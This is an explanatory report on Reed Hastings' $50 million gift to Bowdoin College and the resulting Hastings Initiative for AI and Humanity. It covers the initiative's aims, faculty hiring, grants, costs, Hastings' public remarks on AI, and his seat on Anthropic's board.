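# Reed Hastings' $50 million gift to Bowdoin College and the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity

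## The gift and its stated purposes

On March 24, 2025, Bowdoin College in Brunswick, Maine, announced a $50 million gift from Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and a Bowdoin graduate. The gift established the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity (the Hastings Initiative), a program of teaching, research and public events on artificial intelligence. It was the largest gift in the college's 231-year history, according to the college's press release, *Reed Hastings Gifts $50 Million to Create Artificial Intelligence and Humanity Initiative* (2025).

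Bowdoin is a liberal arts college with about 2,000 students. Like other American liberal arts colleges, it is small and mainly teaches undergraduates, who study across the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences rather than train for one profession. The gift was never likely to fund building AI systems, because doctoral students do much of the laboratory work in academic AI and Bowdoin has no doctoral programs.

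### The donor

Hastings earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Bowdoin in 1983. He traces his interest in AI to Steve Fisk, a mathematics professor there who encouraged him to study the subject in 1982. Hastings said in the press release that Fisk was "about 40 years too early", but that the conversation changed his life. Hastings then joined the Peace Corps and taught high school mathematics in Swaziland. He also taught an introductory beekeeping course there, according to Bowdoin College's *Announcing the Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity*. He earned a master's degree in AI from Stanford in 1988. According to Stanford Law School's short biography, *Reed Hastings*, he founded Pure Software, which made tools for programmers, in 1991, co-founded Netflix in 1997, and ran Netflix for 25 years before becoming its executive chairman in 2023. Since the gift, he has also joined the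 board of the AI company Anthropic.

Hastings had given to Bowdoin and to other educational causes before. In 2017 he gave $5 million to start THRIVE, a program that helps low-income and first-generation students settle in at the college and graduate on time, as Bowdoin College reported in *Netflix CEO Reed Hastings ’83 Funds New Program for Student Success*. In 2020 he and his wife, Patty Quillin, pledged $120 million, split equally among the United Negro College Fund and two historically Black colleges in Atlanta, Morehouse and Spelman. They wanted to help more students graduate with less debt, according to Bowdoin College's *Reed Hastings ’83 Makes $120 Million Gift to Historically Black Colleges*. The AI gift is ten times the size of the THRIVE gift, and its purposes are much harder to measure than graduation numbers or student debt.

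### What Bowdoin said it would do

The college named three initial priorities. It would hire ten new professors in a range of disciplines. It would support current faculty who wanted to "incorporate and interrogate" AI in their teaching, research and artistic work. It would also lead conversations about the uses of AI and the changes it brings, through workshops, symposia and support for student research. The word "interrogate" leaves room for professors who distrust the technology as well as those who want to use it.

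The ten posts are the most lasting of these commitments because each is a faculty line, a permanent professorship that the college assigns to a department and that the department refills when its holder leaves. Departments compete for lines by submitting proposals to the Curriculum and Educational Policy Committee (CEP), which makes a recommendation before the Dean for Academic Affairs decides, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *Hastings Initiative progresses with campus outreach and continues to allocate funds* (2025). For a Hastings line, a department must meet the initiative's own requirements as well as the college's ordinary guidelines. By May 2026 the college had allocated all ten, to departments including anthropology and mathematics, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *Faculty discuss College’s response to federal reporting mandate, new faculty lines* (2026).

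Eric Chown, the professor of digital and computational studies who directs the initiative, told the student newspaper that Bowdoin wanted professors who study AI's impact on society, or who use it to speed up research in fields such as art history, rather than AI engineers. His comments appeared in The Bowdoin Orient's *Reed Hastings ’83 donates $50 million to launch AI initiative* (2025), published four days after the announcement.

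Bowdoin also had a reason to want ten more professors that had little to do with AI. The Bowdoin Orient's *Faculty review proposed updates to academic tenure policy at meeting* (2025) reported that President Safa Zaki presented figures from 2023 at a faculty meeting in December 2025. They showed that Bowdoin had more students per professor than peer colleges with endowments of similar size, and Zaki connected them to her push for a larger faculty. The extra set of requirements ties the new positions to AI.

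### Zaki's argument

Zaki is a cognitive scientist who builds and tests computational models of the mind. She set out the reasoning behind the initiative at her inauguration in October 2023, seventeen months before the gift. She argued that the spread of AI makes a liberal arts education more relevant, because society will need people who understand ethics and complexity, learn from several perspectives and "resist flattened-out explanations". *From Vision to Impact* (2026), Bowdoin College's article for the initiative's first anniversary, traces the college's approach to that speech.

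She later told The Bowdoin Orient that no single field will answer the most important questions of the coming years, a view that favors a college where a philosopher, an economist and a chemist teach the same students. She also said in the press release that people will have to work out what they value in human cognition and what they want AI systems to do or leave alone, questions that technical skill does not settle.

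The phrase "common good" comes from Bowdoin's mission and is vague, but Zaki has been more specific. She described the project to the student newspaper as an effort to give AI's effects the best chance of "benefiting and not hurting humanity". In *Netflix’s Reed Hastings Gives $50 Million to Bowdoin for A.I. Program* (2025), an article in The New York Times, she named two worries, the electricity that AI consumes and the chance that it widens inequality. She sees the college serving the common good through its graduates, who she hopes will "go out and make a difference in the world". With 2,000 students, Bowdoin graduates perhaps 500 people a year, and whatever they do about AI will happen over decades, in jobs that the college does not control.

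It is also what one would expect a college president to conclude. The announcements contain no evidence that liberal arts graduates handle AI more wisely than engineers do, or that courses on AI ethics change what people later do at work. But Zaki was making the argument publicly well before the gift, so she is less likely to have devised it to suit a donor.

The gift came out of months of conversation between Zaki and Hastings, according to The New York Times and the student newspaper, though neither makes clear who approached whom. Zaki said the gift leaves the college "a lot of flexibility" in how to use the money. That is sensible in a field that changes this fast, but it also means that a very wide range of spending would be consistent with the gift.

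### One gift, several descriptions

Bowdoin announced the gift in a press release for outside media, an article on its own website, and a letter from Zaki to faculty, staff and students (Bowdoin College, *A new gift and initiative*, 2025). In the press release, Hastings predicted that AI would become "smarter than humans" and said that people would need deep thinking to keep flourishing. The Bangor Daily News, a Maine newspaper, carried that sentence, but it does not appear in the website article or the letter. In both of those, Hastings instead said he hoped to develop leaders who are "at home" in the technological landscape, and to prepare students and faculty to "critically examine, thoughtfully utilize, and ethically shape AI's trajectory".

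The starkest description of the gift's purposes appeared in the national press. The New York Times reported that Hastings and college officials wanted to make Bowdoin a mecca for studying AI's "risks and consequences", and quoted Hastings on a coming fight for humanity's survival. Zaki's letter to people who work and study at Bowdoin contains no such language. She wrote about new colleagues, time for professors to rework their teaching and research, and "challenges and opportunities". Her interview with the student newspaper was between the two in tone. She spoke of humanity flourishing or floundering, then turned to ethics and to giving faculty time to try new ways of teaching.

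Bowdoin's later descriptions of the initiative closely follow the letter. A job advertisement for a recent graduate to help run the initiative described its subject as the "societal, ethical, and humanistic dimensions" of AI. *Our Approach*, the initiative's statement of purpose, consists largely of questions about when people should refrain from using AI, who benefits and at what cost, and which struggles are necessary for learning. None of the questions concerns AI that escapes human control or threatens human survival, though the statement does mention shaping AI "toward human flourishing".

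The talk of survival came from Hastings, mostly in front of outside audiences, while the college's own descriptions are about ethics, teaching and preparation for working life. This difference may be less significant than it looks, because press offices trim quotations for many reasons and a letter to professors will naturally focus on professors. Someone who read only the national coverage might have expected a center for research on catastrophic risk. The three priorities neither commit Bowdoin to such research nor rule it out.

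### The advisory committee

Zaki assigned an advisory committee of seven professors, chaired by Chown, to turn these purposes into a program. The other six were Martin Abel (economics), Aliosha Barranco Lopez (philosophy), Allison Cooper (Romance languages and cinema studies), Willi Lempert (anthropology), Fernando Nascimento (digital and computational studies) and Beth Stemmler (chemistry). Lempert joined in the fall of 2025, shortly after Barranco Lopez left for a sabbatical.

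Hastings' phrase about examining, utilizing and shaping AI became the committee's charge almost word for word. According to the *Report of the Hastings Advisory Committee for AI and Humanity (2025-2026)*, by Abel, Cooper and colleagues, Zaki also asked the committee to establish Bowdoin as a leader among liberal arts colleges in developing AI for the common good. The committee had a term of a year and a half and first met on April 4, 2025. Zaki gave it three further tasks: to write a mission statement for the initiative, to propose an organizational structure that could last, and to identify the resources and activities that would best support the college's engagement with AI. The members planned to take these up in summer 2026, so the initiative hired staff and awarded grants for more than a year without a settled mission statement. This fits Chown's remark to The Bowdoin Orient that part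 of the first year's work was figuring out what the initiative would look like in the long run.

The committee advised the CEP and the academic deans on the ten professorships but took no part in vetting or approving departments' proposals, according to Abel and colleagues. The Bowdoin Orient had reported in March 2025 that the committee would handle the hiring. The committee did supply the criterion for a Hastings hire, which is that each new professor's work should fall under at least one of three headings: thoughtful use of AI, critical examination of it, or ethical guidance. A scholar who studies only the harms of AI would therefore qualify, as would one who uses it purely as a research tool.

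The 2025 announcements describe no role for Hastings in the initiative, and they leave unclear whether he has any informal influence over it. For the THRIVE program, by contrast, the college said in 2017 that he would join four educators who would follow its progress, advise its leaders and meet its students on campus every year.

### The terms of the money

An endowment is donated money that a college invests and keeps, spending only a small share each year. Bowdoin's was worth $2.9 billion in June 2025. Bowdoin College (2025) explained in its annual report on returns that it leaves the principal untouched, distributes part of the investment earnings and reinvests the rest. According to student government minutes, Bowdoin College's *10/22/2025 General Assembly Notes* (2025), the college bases each year's spending on an average over twelve quarters so that one bad year in the markets does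 not force sudden cuts.

It is unclear whether all $50 million went into the endowment. Zaki's letter calls the gift "this endowment", and Chown told the student newspaper that the initiative's timeline is "forever". The permanent professorships also suggest an endowment, since they need permanent income. But the press release does not describe the gift as endowed, and Bowdoin has not published how much it will invest and how much it will spend. Bowdoin was clearer about the THRIVE gift in 2017, when it announced that it would spend all of it on developing and expanding that program.

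The payment schedule is also unclear. Zaki wrote that the college "has received" the gift. In the job advertisement, Hastings has "committed" the sum, which could also describe a pledge payable over several years. The gift agreement is not public. In May 2026 the newest items on the college's public list, Bowdoin College's *Financial Documents*, were audited statements for 2023–24 and a tax filing for 2022–23, both from before the gift. The remaining sources are the announcements, which are evidence only of what Hastings and Bowdoin intended in March 2025. They cannot show what conditions he attached or what happens to the money if the college's priorities change.

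Endowment distributions covered 51 percent of Bowdoin's $243 million operating budget, or about $124 million. That is 4.3 to 4.8 percent of the endowment, depending on whether it is valued at the end or the start of the fiscal year. At those rates, the gift would yield roughly $2.1 million to $2.4 million a year if all $50 million were endowed. Divided among ten professors, that is $210,000 to $240,000 each, and the same money would also have to cover every grant, fellowship and visiting speaker.

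## What Hastings has said about AI, and his seat on Anthropic's board

Hastings has given several interviews on AI since the gift, most of them about schools and work. Two months after the gift, he joined the board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

### Warnings in 2025

When Bowdoin announced the gift in March 2025, Hastings told The New York Times that people would be "fighting for the survival of humanity and the flourishing of humanity". He expected AI to bring a much bigger change than social networking had, and he wanted to start early, "before we're overwhelmed by the problems". Davis (2025) repeated the remarks in Entrepreneur, in *‘We’re Going to Be Fighting for the Survival of Humanity’*.

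Hastings sat on Facebook's board for eight years, and he told the interviewer Graham Bensinger that the company's brand fell the whole time despite every effort to reverse the decline. His comparison suggests he thinks people began dealing with the harms of social media too late. It is unclear from these remarks how he thought AI might threaten survival.

His statement on joining Anthropic's board in May 2025 was milder. He said the company was very optimistic about AI's benefits and "very aware of the economic, social, and safety challenges", and that he believed in its approach.

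Hastings voiced his frankest doubts about AI around October 2025, on an education podcast called Class Disrupted. He compared AI to the bulldozer, which mechanized digging, and said AI was doing the same for thinking, though not for feeling. He said it was "on track to be better than us at basically all aspects of thinking", and seemed to consider it a detail whether that takes two years or twenty. He added that it was not clear the change would benefit humans, according to the transcript Horn published, *Netflix's Reed Hastings on the Impact of AI on Schools*, though Horn's co-host, Diane Tavenner, had introduced him as a "pragmatic AI optimist".

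### Schools, jobs and abundance in 2026

Hastings returned to the podcast in April 2026 for a live recording at the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference. He had once chaired California's State Board of Education, and he told the audience there was "very little to show for it" because later administrations had dismantled what worked. Horn's *Reed Hastings on What It Will Take for AI to be Different* presents the conversation as the moment when Hastings accepted that the traditional classroom itself is the problem.

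In excerpts collected by Shimabukuro (2026), Hastings says that schools should try doing without teachers who lecture to a class. Each child would learn individually from software, and teachers would concentrate on projects and on social and emotional learning. He is paying for a trial in which 50 ordinary second graders each get a human tutor all day for a full school year. At his figure of $100,000 per child, the trial would cost about $5 million. He suspects that the children will learn twice as fast as they do now, which would give AI developers a target. Because the trial, as he describes it, uses human tutors, a good result would show how much children gain from individual attention but not whether software can provide it.

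This seems slightly at odds with a gift that pays for ten human professors, though Hastings was talking about schoolchildren, and Bowdoin's classes are already small. The advisory committee wants the new hires to increase one-on-one contact between professors and students, according to Abel and colleagues. Both plans aim to provide individual attention but differ on who or what should give it.

At the same event Hastings predicted "mostly positive" changes and argued that people should weigh AI's harms against its benefits. He said Americans already accept about 40,000 road deaths a year in exchange for being able to drive, and that self-driving cars could eliminate 90 percent of them. Weighing harms against benefits works for harms that a society can absorb, but much less well for threats to humanity's survival, because nobody might be left to benefit.

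He seems to agree. Later that month, on LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's podcast, Possible, he described two kinds of danger from AI. One is a catastrophe that ends civilization, which he considers improbable but thinks people should guard against as they do nuclear war, because recovery would be impossible. The other is people using AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, which he thinks the industry can handle with shared technical safeguards and, eventually, regulation. This account comes from an automated summary of the episode, *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings* (2026), so it is more reliable for his general position than for his wording.

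The press paid more attention to what he said on Possible about education. He said science and engineering "practically took over" Stanford, and he thought universities might now turn back to history and literature. If he had a three-year-old today, he would be "doubling down on the emotional skills". He expected many companies to employ fewer software engineers, but saw a substantial chance that demand for more software would create other jobs. He also predicted an "era of abundance" within 20 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Reed Hastings says AI will drive a return to humanities*, presented the Bowdoin gift as funding for this return to the humanities, but that is the reporter's interpretation. The gift came a year earlier, and its ten professorships were never reserved for the humanities.

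Elsewhere, Hastings has been less cheerful about jobs. He and Bensinger discussed a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the loss of 20 percent of white-collar jobs. Recall's *Why AI Is an Even Bigger Deal Than You Think* (2026), another automated summary, covers a TED video posted in July 2026. According to the summary, Hastings said that past economic upheavals were manageable because they were slow and local, and that the main uncertainty is the speed of this one. He raised the possibility of high unemployment alongside fast growth and a strong stock market. He proposed a public fund like those of Alaska and Norway, which invest oil revenue, so that every citizen would share in the gains. The summary also mentions some experts' concern that the chance of AI threatening humanity's existence is above 10 percent, but does not make clear whether Hastings shares it.

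By August 2026 he was talking to chief executives about competition. In *Reed Hastings on life after Netflix and the coming ‘creative destruction’*, he told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) that AI had become roughly twice as good every year for a decade, and that at that rate it would be 32 times smarter in five years. He said a company could respond by halving its workforce or by using the extra capacity to attack its rivals. The figure of 32 comes from five annual doublings. Hastings named no measure of "good" or "smart" that doubles, and in April he had hedged the same idea with "let's call it", so the claim is best treated as a rule of thumb for very fast progress.

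### How far his emphasis has changed

Hastings' central prediction has changed little. In Bowdoin's press release he expected AI to become "smarter than humans", and in August 2026 he expected it to be "so much more intelligent than us". His fears have broadened. In 2025 he worried about survival and whether humans would benefit at all, and in 2026 he talked more about lost jobs and how to share the wealth. His recommendations have changed most, from "get started early" to specific advice about tutoring, emotional skills and a public fund.

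The overall tone is more optimistic, but I would not read much into that. People say different things at a conference of education technology companies or in a newsletter for chief executives than in an announcement about AI and humanity, and reporters choose what to quote. Hastings also seems to have kept his doubts after joining Anthropic's board, since he questioned whether AI would benefit humans about five months later.

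### The seat on Anthropic's board

Anthropic announced Hastings' appointment to its board on May 28, 2025 (Zeff, 2025, *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose him. This independent body selects some of Anthropic's directors and advises the company on how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and trustees have no financial stake in the company (Anthropic, 2026).

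The Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, said it chose Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". Anthropic cited the Bowdoin gift as an example. It described the Hastings Initiative as a research program on how AI will transform work, relationships and education, and wrote that these areas "align closely with Anthropic's own research priorities". The description leaves out teaching, a large part of what Bowdoin had promised. Zeff instead stressed that Hastings' experience on the boards of Netflix, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Meta could help a startup grow into a major company.

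Hastings was still on Anthropic's board in August 2026. Earlier that year the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which brought the board to seven and gave Trust-appointed directors a majority, according to Anthropic. That majority does not give the Trust full control of the company. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the filing created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, says the founders will largely run the company through a special share and can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an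 AI safety body.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that investors paid $83 a share in the offering and that the price closed at $88.91 on November 20. The trustees who appointed Hastings may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but the company does not describe this rule as covering the directors they appoint. The size of any shareholding would affect the strength of Hastings' interest in the company, but he would have an interest even if he owned no shares, because directors owe duties to their company.

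He has left Netflix's board. The company announced in April 2026 that he would not stand for re-election in June and would focus on philanthropy and other pursuits, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Co-Founder Reed Hastings Will Leave Board in June* (2026). He remains a sizable Netflix shareholder and now runs Powder Mountain, a ski resort in Utah. According to Edgecliffe-Johnson, Hastings and his wife have given more than $1 billion to education, about twenty times the Bowdoin gift.

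### Is there a conflict of interest?

Hastings is a director of Anthropic, an AI company, and his name is on a program that is supposed to examine AI critically. Even if no one has behaved badly, this is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense if he has any say in the program, and it at least looks awkward if he has none.

Hastings gave Bowdoin the money before he joined Anthropic's board, which is mostly reassuring. But Anthropic did not say when the Trust first approached him, so it could have done so while he and Zaki were still discussing the gift. The only influence documented in Anthropic's announcement is that the gift strengthened his credentials for the board.

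Professors run the program. The advisory committee reviews grant applications, and the college allocates the faculty positions through its own process. The committee told candidates for the new posts that they would not have to do extra work for the initiative, because it did not want to hurt their chances of tenure. This gives the new professors some protection from pressure by the initiative, or by anyone acting through it. Abel and colleagues' account of the first year mentions Hastings only as the source of the gift and describes no role for Anthropic in grants, hiring or events.

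Anthropic's products appear in the program. In April 2026 the initiative helped run a student workshop on prompting and Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that carries out office tasks, and four weeks later it held another on Cowork for faculty. One student project used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. But the initiative also held a drop-in session in February on Google's NotebookLM, and it has written two guides to LibreChat, the platform through which Bowdoin gives students and staff access to models from several companies. Anthropic is one of the leading AI developers, so one would expect a college program on AI to hold workshops on its products with or without Hastings on the board.

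No source shows Hastings or Anthropic influencing the program. Bowdoin might still avoid embarrassing Hastings without being asked, because he has made at least two large gifts to the college and could make another. That kind of self-restraint would be harder to check, since it would leave little trace in an annual report.

Disclosing Hastings' seat on Anthropic's board would be an easy partial remedy, but Bowdoin has missed at least one chance to do it. Bowdoin News' *Reed Hastings ’83 on AI Shifting Focus Back to the Humanities* repeated his remarks about the humanities and identified him as Netflix's chairman and the donor behind the initiative. It did not mention Anthropic, which was then the connection most relevant to his views on AI. The Fortune article it drew on also left out the board seat.

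The advisory committee has recommended that Bowdoin ensure professors in every discipline have access to frontier models, the most capable ones on the market. It did not name a supplier. If Bowdoin follows the advice, it will have to decide which companies to pay, and Anthropic, where Hastings sits on the board, is an obvious candidate.

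## What the money has paid for

The ten professorships will last longer and cost more than anything else the gift funds. By late 2026 Bowdoin had decided which departments would get them but was still looking for most of the professors. It had already assembled a small staff, awarded 57 grants to faculty and staff and 24 to students, and set up a calendar of events.

### The ten faculty lines

Departments applied to the CEP for the ten faculty positions under the advisory committee's three headings of use, critique and ethical guidance. According to Abel and colleagues, the committee also suggested spreading the positions across the college's divisions but left the choice of departments to the CEP.

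Anthropology, neuroscience and philosophy received faculty positions in 2025. The Bowdoin Orient reported that the CEP announced the other seven at a faculty meeting on May 1, 2026. The research focus below comes mainly from the college's job advertisements.

| Department or program | Allocated | Research focus | State of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 2025 | Critical work on the challenges of AI, in cultural anthropology or contemporary archaeology | College reported a hire, to start in fall 2026 |
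| Neuroscience | 2025 | Broad search, with no narrow AI topic | College reported a hire, to start in fall 2027 |
| Philosophy | 2025 | Philosophy of AI, preferably ethics or the philosophy of mind and cognitive science | College reported a hire, then opened a new search for July 2027 |
| Cinema studies | May 2026 | AI and either documentary or television | Search for July 2027 |
| Computer science | May 2026 | AI, especially trustworthy AI or language processing | Search for July 2027 |
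| Earth and oceanographic science | May 2026 | AI applied to geoscience | Search for July 2027 |
| Education | May 2026 | Not given when the CEP announced the line | Search planned for 2026–27 |
| Government and legal studies | May 2026 | Law or regulation of AI, or AI in policy-making | Search for July 2027 |
| Latin American, Caribbean and Latinx studies | May 2026 | Not given when the CEP announced the line | Search planned for 2026–27 |
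| Mathematics | May 2026 | Probability, preferably linked to the mathematics of AI | Search for July 2027 |

Bowdoin's statements about the philosophy post conflict. Its first-anniversary article in spring 2026 counted the first three posts as filled, with the philosopher due to start that fall. In July the college was looking for a philosopher again. *Assistant Professor of Philosophy (AI)* describes one of the ten Hastings positions, starting in July 2027, in nearly the same words Bowdoin used for the first search in September 2025. Philosophy received only one Hastings position, so this is almost certainly the same post. Perhaps the chosen candidate withdrew, or the college counted an offer as a hire. The new advertisement does not mention an earlier hire.

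The anniversary article does not name any of the three people. If the anthropologist arrived on schedule, one of the ten professors was working at Bowdoin twenty months after the gift.

### Posts that departments already wanted

Before the Hastings lines existed, the philosophy department applied for a fifth faculty line in an ordinary round of allocations, which the college paid for from a $96 million pool raised in a campaign. The six lines in that round went to economics, education, environmental studies, mathematics, neuroscience and psychology, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *CEP adds six new faculty lines* (2025). Matthew Stuart, who chairs philosophy, told the Orient that his department's application had come close. The college then invited the department to resubmit it for a Hastings line, and the second application succeeded.

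Education, mathematics and neuroscience each received a post in both rounds. Many candidates for the ordinary neuroscience post already used AI in their research, and the program encouraged them to apply for the Hastings post too. Environmental studies sought someone in digital and computational methods for its ordinary post, so Bowdoin was already hiring in related subjects without Hastings' money.

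The gift therefore did much to meet existing needs, which seems a reasonable use of it. Without it, the philosophy department might have waited years for a fifth professor. Some of the ten new professors will also teach subjects other than AI. Stuart expects the new philosopher to do so because the department is small, and the government professor will take a turn teaching an introductory course in comparative politics or international relations.

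The college also hopes the ten will work together across departments. Manuel Diaz-Rios, who directs the neuroscience program, said the advertisements told applicants they would join a cohort that would help Bowdoin see where AI is heading. The advisory committee has promised new professors no extra duties, so the cohort will depend on their willingness to take part.

### Which posts bear on AI risk

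None of the six job advertisements from 2026 mentions the catastrophes or deliberate misuse that Hastings has warned about, though some of the jobs could involve work on those dangers.

On the technical side, the computer science position comes closest to safety research. In Bowdoin College's job posting, *Assistant Professor of Computer Science*, the department especially encourages applicants who work on trustworthy AI, including privacy and interpretability. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and it matters for safety because developers want to find faulty or deceptive reasoning before they rely on a model. But the department equally encourages applicants in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, so the person it hires may do no safety research.

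The government department wants someone who studies the law or regulation of AI, or the use of AI in policy-making, according to Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Government and Legal Studies (AI)*. A specialist in regulation could study the kind of rules Hastings thinks the industry will eventually need, while someone who studies how governments use AI would work on quite different problems.

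The posts in philosophy, anthropology and cinema studies are mostly about AI's ethics and its place in society. Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Anthropology (AI)* calls for research on "globally significant challenges" of AI, which could include catastrophic risk. Bowdoin's *Assistant Professor of Cinema Studies* describes a post covering AI's social, political, aesthetic, economic or ethical dimensions in documentary or television.

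The earth science post involves AI mainly as a research tool. The department prefers applicants who study how the earth's surface changes over thousands to millions of years, but every applicant must also submit a page on their philosophy and use of AI (Bowdoin College, 2026). The neuroscience post probably involves AI in the same way, judging by how its candidates used it. The mathematics post concerns the theory underlying AI. Bowdoin College's *Assistant Professor of Mathematics* only states a preference for AI-related work, but it requires applicants to give examples of their engagement with the mathematics of machine learning. Unlike the other 2026 advertisements, it does not state outright that the gift funds the post, though the subject and start date are consistent with that.

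On this rough sorting, two posts could bear directly on AI risk, three examine AI's ethics or social effects, and three use AI or study its mathematics. The posts in education and Latin American studies could fit any of these groups. Even a professor who chooses to study AI risk will also have to teach, usually two courses a semester, and will have no doctoral students.

### Staff and students

The initiative's staff have done much of its daily work while the college looks for professors. In summer 2025 it hired two postdoctoral associates and two postbaccalaureate fellows who had just graduated from Bowdoin. According to Bowdoin College's *The Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity Summer 2025 Report to Faculty* (2025), the associates were Adrienne Kinney, an applied mathematician who had helped develop a way to certify that machine learning systems can be trusted, and Collin Lucken, a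 philosopher who works on AI and democratization. The fellows, Jenna Barac and Anya Workman, had both majored in digital and computational studies alongside a social science.

The four write guides, run workshops and help grant recipients with technical problems. By July 2026 Kinney had become a visiting assistant professor, according to Porter's *Harnessing AI for the Common Good* (2026). Bowdoin College's *Team* now lists Lucken as the only postdoctoral associate.

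Six student ambassadors receive a stipend to teach other students about AI and report student opinions to the staff. In Bowdoin College's *Student Ambassadors Recruited as Part of the Hastings Initiative* (2025), one ambassador described testing AI tools with professors and introducing the tools to classes. Two of the original six are still ambassadors in 2026–27, alongside four new ones.

*The Bowdoin Orient* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the initiative began offering students grants of up to $1,000, with priority for honors projects and independent studies. The initiative approved 24 grants in the first round. One student is building an app to help nonprofits find funders, and another is testing whether people change their behavior when they learn about AI's environmental impact. A second round closed on October 1, 2026. According to Bowdoin College's *Student Opportunities*, recipients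 need only submit a paragraph or two about their experience when they finish, so the college will learn little about results unless the students publish them elsewhere.

Five students also held eight-week summer fellowships in 2026. Their projects included an app that coaches students who procrastinate and a tool for practicing spoken Spanish. Abel and colleagues had expected many fellows to work with local nonprofits, but Porter doesn't mention any projects that did.

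### Grants to faculty and staff

The advisory committee awarded 57 grants to faculty and staff in the initiative's first full year. About 36 percent went to humanities and fine arts, 26 percent to social and behavioral sciences, 24 percent to natural sciences and mathematics, and 14 percent to interdisciplinary work, according to Abel and colleagues. The college has lowered the limit on each type of grant since introducing it.

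| Type of grant | Number awarded | Original limit | Limit by the end of 2025–26 | Limit in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore AI | 24 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Project Seed Funding | 28 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| Full Project | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The 57 grants would have cost $226,000 if every recipient had received the original maximum, compared with at most $119,000 under the fall 2026 limits. Abel and colleagues link the first cut in seed funding to the introduction of the larger full project grants. Bowdoin College's *Research Grants* gives no reason for the later cuts. The initiative has also stopped paying for software for detecting AI-written text, travel and hardware. Its staff had already circulated an infographic against such detectors in April 2026.

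Spending was lower than the limits imply. The smallest grant was $165, and most of the first Explore AI recipients bought subscriptions to AI tools or paid for events. The college's tutoring center won seed funding to buy its tutors access to an AI model but held off spending it after Bowdoin launched LibreChat.

The grants have gone to critics of AI as well as enthusiasts. Bowdoin College's *Research Projects* describes 21 funded projects in some detail. It labels ten as critical examination, and five of those have no other label. One is a theater production that sets Shakespeare against machine learning, and its description begins with the claim that artificial intelligence is not intelligent. The label "ethically shape" is less informative because the college applies it to projects that build AI systems of any kind, including a chemistry project that predicts how light-activated catalysts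 behave.

The advisory committee reviews seed grant applications, and two of its members, Martin Abel and Fernando Nascimento, have received seed grants jointly with colleagues. The published grant rules do not specify whether members step aside when their own proposals are reviewed. Some overlap is hard to avoid at a small college, and the sums are modest, but a stated rule would be easy to add.

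### Two funded projects

Erik Nelson, an environmental economist, received seed funding to build an AI system that can reproduce the methods behind the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of American greenhouse gas emissions if official reporting stops. Henry Risch, a student who worked on the system in summer 2026, told Porter that the government had failed to publish the annual inventory for the first time in 30 years and had cut back a program through which some 8,000 industrial facilities report their emissions.

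Much of an emissions inventory is multiplication, such as the amount of each fuel burned times the emissions per unit of that fuel. The hard part is finding the right method and figures among a large number of technical documents. The team finished assembling a collection of EPA documents in February 2026. The system searches this collection and combines it with regularly updated Department of Energy fuel data and Python code. Users can ask about past or current emissions in plain English and should get an answer with citations.

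In July the team was still developing the public interface. The system could be tested by recalculating a year that the EPA has already covered and comparing the totals, but neither Porter nor the college's project list mentions such a test. Even if it passed, the system could not replace figures that factories no longer report. Josie Fischman, a student who worked on the project earlier, told The Bowdoin Orient that she still felt "very anti-AI in many ways" but had come to see how the technology could help.

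In one project, Ezgi Yildiz, a government professor, uses language models to classify decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The models and human coders agreed 80 to 84 percent of the time, according to Bowdoin College, which calls this encouraging. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two human coders agree with each other. The disagreements could also distort a study if the models tend to err in one direction. Yildiz plans to refine the method.

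### Events and work with other colleges

The initiative gives each year a theme. The first was health, and the initiative brought in a psychiatrist who runs behavioral health services, a physician who led a workshop on health data, and a scholar of privacy in digital medicine. The theme for 2026–27 is creativity. On October 1, 2026, a dozen people attended a workshop on imagining the future, led by Loes Damhof, who holds a UNESCO chair in the subject. They described the world they expected in 2076, then the one they wanted, and found it harder to be specific about the world they wanted, according to The Bowdoin Orient's *UNESCO Chair Loes Damhof leads workshop on AI, futures literacy* (2026).

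Other visitors included Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. The initiative chose his book, which is about making AI systems do what people intend, for a campus reading group. No other part of its programming deals as clearly with the control of AI, the subject of Hastings' gravest warnings.

About sixty students from Bowdoin, Bates and Colby built apps with AI and attended workshops at a day-long hackathon in October 2025. The initiative also ran a two-day course for faculty in January 2026. Its website has an Environmental Impact Hub about AI's energy use, one of the worries Zaki named when the college announced the gift. Abel and colleagues list events month by month but give no attendance figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the campus the program has reached.

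Bowdoin began meeting regularly with Colby and Connecticut College about AI in November 2025. The timeline in Abel and colleagues lists four more colleges in the group by May 2026 (Middlebury, Trinity, Carleton and Le Moyne), but their main text gives the number as six. So far the group has mostly produced webinars. In August 2026, speakers from Carleton, Connecticut College and Trinity discussed whether AI in coursework can fit the purposes of a liberal arts education (Bowdoin College, *Aligning AI with Liberal Arts Values*, 2026).

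### What it costs

Bowdoin has not published a budget for the initiative, but the advertised salaries and grant limits allow a rough estimate. Computer science and mathematics offer new professors $122,000 to $128,000 a year. Philosophy, government, cinema studies and earth science offer $92,000 to $98,000. If the other four of the ten posts pay the lower rate, starting salaries total $980,000 to $1.04 million a year.

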